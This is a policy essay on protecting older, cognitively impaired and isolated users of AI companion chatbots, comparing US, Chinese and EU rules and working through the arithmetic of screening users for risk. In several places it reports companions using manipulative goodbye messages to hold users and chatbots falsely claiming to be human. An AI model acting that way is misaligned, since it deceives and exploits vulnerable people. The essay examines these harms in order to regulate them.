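The Senior Chatbot Protection Act would prohibit chatbots from falsely claiming to be human, regardless of the user's age. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York's second law bars them from pretending to be human only when the user is a child. A 76-year-old New Yorker who has had a stroke will therefore have to rely on the reminder every three hours.

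California's SB 243 requires companies to tell adults that a companion is artificial only if it would otherwise mislead a reasonable person. A person with dementia may be misled when a reasonable person would not be, so the law may not require a notice for the user who most needs one. The EU's AI Act makes a similar exception where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, although it takes the context into account.

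A reminder that appears after three hours will never reach someone who talks to a companion for an hour every night, so they would see only the notice at the start, if there is one. JCOTS suggests a label that stays visible throughout the conversation. This avoids interrupting someone at a bad moment, but people may stop noticing it, and Wongbandue's chatbot already had a label.

Some users with impaired memory will forget that a companion is an AI, however clearly they are told. Companies could protect them by preventing companions from giving out real addresses or agreeing to meet in person, which would work even if the user never understood what the companion was. Adults could still plan imaginary dates at fictional restaurants.

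### Plain exits

De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on farewells come closest to testing plain exits. The researchers assigned the farewells at random, so the wording must be why people left sooner after a neutral one. But the experiments measured time in the app, not loneliness or dependence, and included only people who had just started using the companion.

China already requires providers to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, and bars them from using further conversation to hold the user back. The rule seems workable, since one of the six apps in De Freitas and colleagues' audit never used manipulative messages when users said goodbye.

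An exit rule would help only users who say goodbye before leaving, and most companion users don't. It also might not cover a notification sent an hour later saying the companion misses them. Regulators have dealt with something similar on dating sites. Chen and Hiniker describe how Match Group sent people misleading messages saying that someone liked them, to bring them back or sell them a subscription. An FTC order now restricts the company's deceptive advertising and requires it to make cancellation simpler.

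### Spending delays

Companion apps could delay payments, as banks can. For example, an app could hold any purchase above a certain amount until the next morning, or stop selling extra messages while the user is quarreling with the companion. A user who wants to pay at midnight to win the companion back might change their mind by morning. In China, parents can limit what a minor spends in these apps, but the rules give older users no similar option.

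No known trial has tested a delay on companion purchases, although companies could easily run one and may have unpublished results. A delay would probably help most people only a little, since the average user spends little. It could do more for the few who spend heavily, particularly if they can choose the limit themselves while calm.

A companion may also influence what people do with money outside the app. The Senior Chatbot Protection Act would require a chatbot to recognise when someone wants advice on a serious decision, such as moving their retirement savings, and to tell them to check with a trusted person or a professional. This message resembles a warning on a payment screen. On Alipay, warnings about the particular risk prevented more fraud than a general one. Users may soon stop reading a standard paragraph that appears in every conversation about money.

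### A contact chosen in advance

Like a broker, an AI companion company could keep a trusted contact for each user, a friend or relative it could alert when the user seems to be in danger. China now requires this for some emergencies, but there is no known evaluation of whether it works. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that neither the Chinese nor the Californian approach had been tested at scale.

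A call from a companion company to a contact the user has named would be more intrusive than one from a bank, because a bank can ask about a single large transfer, while the company's concern comes from intimate conversations. Some users confide in a companion because they can't talk to their family, and a few may be hiding from the relative they named years ago. Users should be able to change the contact easily and decide beforehand what the company may reveal.

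The most isolated users may have nobody to name as a contact. A volunteer or a local charity could take the role, but would know less about what is normal for that person. An alert also helps only if the contact can act on it. Wongbandue's family couldn't stop him from leaving, although an alert telling them whom he planned to meet might have helped.

China's draft rules would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger's sudden appearance in a seemingly private conversation could make matters worse. The final rules omit this requirement.

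### Outreach to heavy users

An AI companion company could identify heavy users from its records, much as Project Sunbird identified likely fraud victims from money transfers. But heavy use is weaker evidence of harm than repeated payments to a stranger abroad. A housebound person may talk to a companion for three hours a day and be better off for it.

A change in behavior, such as a sharp rise in use together with less talk of friends, might be a better signal. Texting a fellow student eased first-year students' loneliness but texting a chatbot did not, so the message could offer isolated users an introduction to a befriending service besides a warning. However, most companies have little financial reason to send customers elsewhere.

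No known trial has tested this kind of outreach with companion users. The message might work better if it came from an outside organisation, as the Australian letters did, but the company would then have to give that organisation the names of people it considered vulnerable.

Outreach may be most useful when a company is about to shut down a companion, because the company knows who will be affected. China's rules require providers to give users advance notice when possible and to let them copy their chat histories. These measures could soften the loss for users who would grieve, but nobody seems to have compared the effects of abrupt and gradual closures.

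### The arithmetic of screening

Alerts and outreach require a company to decide which users are at risk. Suppose, for illustration, 1.7% of 10,000 users are at risk, and a screen catches 70% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The screen would find 119 of the 170 users at risk and miss 51. It would also flag 983 users who were not at risk, so only about one in nine flagged users would be at risk.

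The following table shows how the result for 10,000 users changes with other assumed rates.

| People at risk | Share of them the screen catches | Share of others it wrongly flags | At-risk people found | Others flagged | Share of flagged people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 70% | 10% | 119 | 983 | 11% |
| 170 | 90% | 10% | 153 | 983 | 13% |
| 170 | 70% | 1% | 119 | 98 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 10% | 700 | 900 | 44% |

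Screening that catches more of the people at risk barely raises the share of flags that are correct. Reducing false alarms raises it much more, because almost all users are not at risk, and the screen could flag any of them by mistake. The screen also works better where risk is common, for example among people a memory clinic has referred, than among all users of an app.

A second check would remove many false alarms. If it had the same accuracy as the first and made unrelated mistakes, 83 people at risk and 98 others would still be flagged. But the two checks together would miss 87 of the 170 people at risk, more than half. Two checks on the same conversations would tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

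An intervention also may not help everyone who is correctly flagged. If it worked for a quarter of the 119 people correctly flagged, it would help about 30 of them, and the company would have wrongly flagged about 33 people for each one it helped. At the same rates, screening the estimated 52 million users of companion apps would produce about 5.1 million false alarms.

A screen accurate enough to justify adjusting a setting may be far too inaccurate to justify a phone call to a user's family. If the company only makes the app less pushy, the people flagged by mistake lose almost nothing. But if it calls their children, it has told 983 families about private conversations for no good reason.

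Age limits are screens too, though much cruder ones. The legal paper *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises China's rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and proposes considering people's mental state as well. That would cover a young adult with severe depression, whom an age limit misses. But a company can check a user's age once, while it would have to keep monitoring their mental state because that changes.

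### Protecting everyone or only some people

Making AI companions safer for everyone avoids mistakes in identifying who is vulnerable. It also protects people before they show signs of trouble, and people who are vulnerable for only a few months. The privacy group EPIC (2026) takes this approach in a model bill that would require companies to tell users regularly that chatbots are not people, publish safety figures and get adults' consent before training on their conversations. The bill would also let users sue over some violations.

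Universal rules can also take away something people value. Based on Kirk and colleagues' trial, making every companion cold might prevent signs of dependency in about one user in 23. But the other 22 would also lose the warmth, which is the main reason many people use a companion. Average emotional health in the trial was the same either way, so imposing coldness on everyone is hard to justify.

The same objection does not apply to requiring companions to let users leave without pressure. Few people would choose a companion that makes them feel guilty for going to bed, and those who enjoy a clingy character could ask for one. Hardly anyone benefits when a chatbot lies in answer to a sincere question about whether it is human. Rules against both behaviours can cover everyone, with an exception for role-play that the user has clearly requested.

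JCOTS recommends safer defaults for features that help some users and harm others. A chatbot would start with limited flattery, few human-like traits and no romance, and adults could change these settings. This respects their choices, but it may do little for the people at greatest risk, since someone desperate for love will probably turn on the romantic mode quickly. Defaults work best against influences that people don't seek out, such as a general assistant that begins to flirt.

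SB 1119 could protect all users as a side effect. A company that doesn't want to check ages in California can give the protections meant for children to every user, including adults with cognitive impairments. Adults who want a romantic companion might then find it restricted, or have to prove their age. New York's second law limits the loss of privacy from age checks by requiring companies to delete age data and to offer at least one way to prove age without a government identity document.

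*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues against age verification and blanket bans, and favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The case against bans is stronger for adults, who have a right to make choices their relatives dislike. But parental controls have no fair equivalent for most older people. A daughter who can read her mother's chats might prevent a disaster, but her mother might also lose the only place where she can speak privately, including about her daughter.

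Targeted protection is easiest to defend when people choose it themselves. Someone with an early diagnosis of dementia who still understands the choice could name a contact, set a spending limit and decide what should trigger an alert. A company could offer the same settings to everyone, so that using them would not mark a person as impaired. The company should contact someone without the user's earlier consent only when there are signs of immediate danger, such as a plan for suicide.

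Somebody has to check that a company's protections work for vulnerable users. An audit with ordinary test users could miss a companion that manipulates only the few users who respond to manipulation. The Senior Chatbot Protection Act would require companies to report serious incidents in five age bands, from under 50 to 85 or over. Companies would not have to collect anyone's age for this purpose, which protects privacy but means many reports could lack an age.
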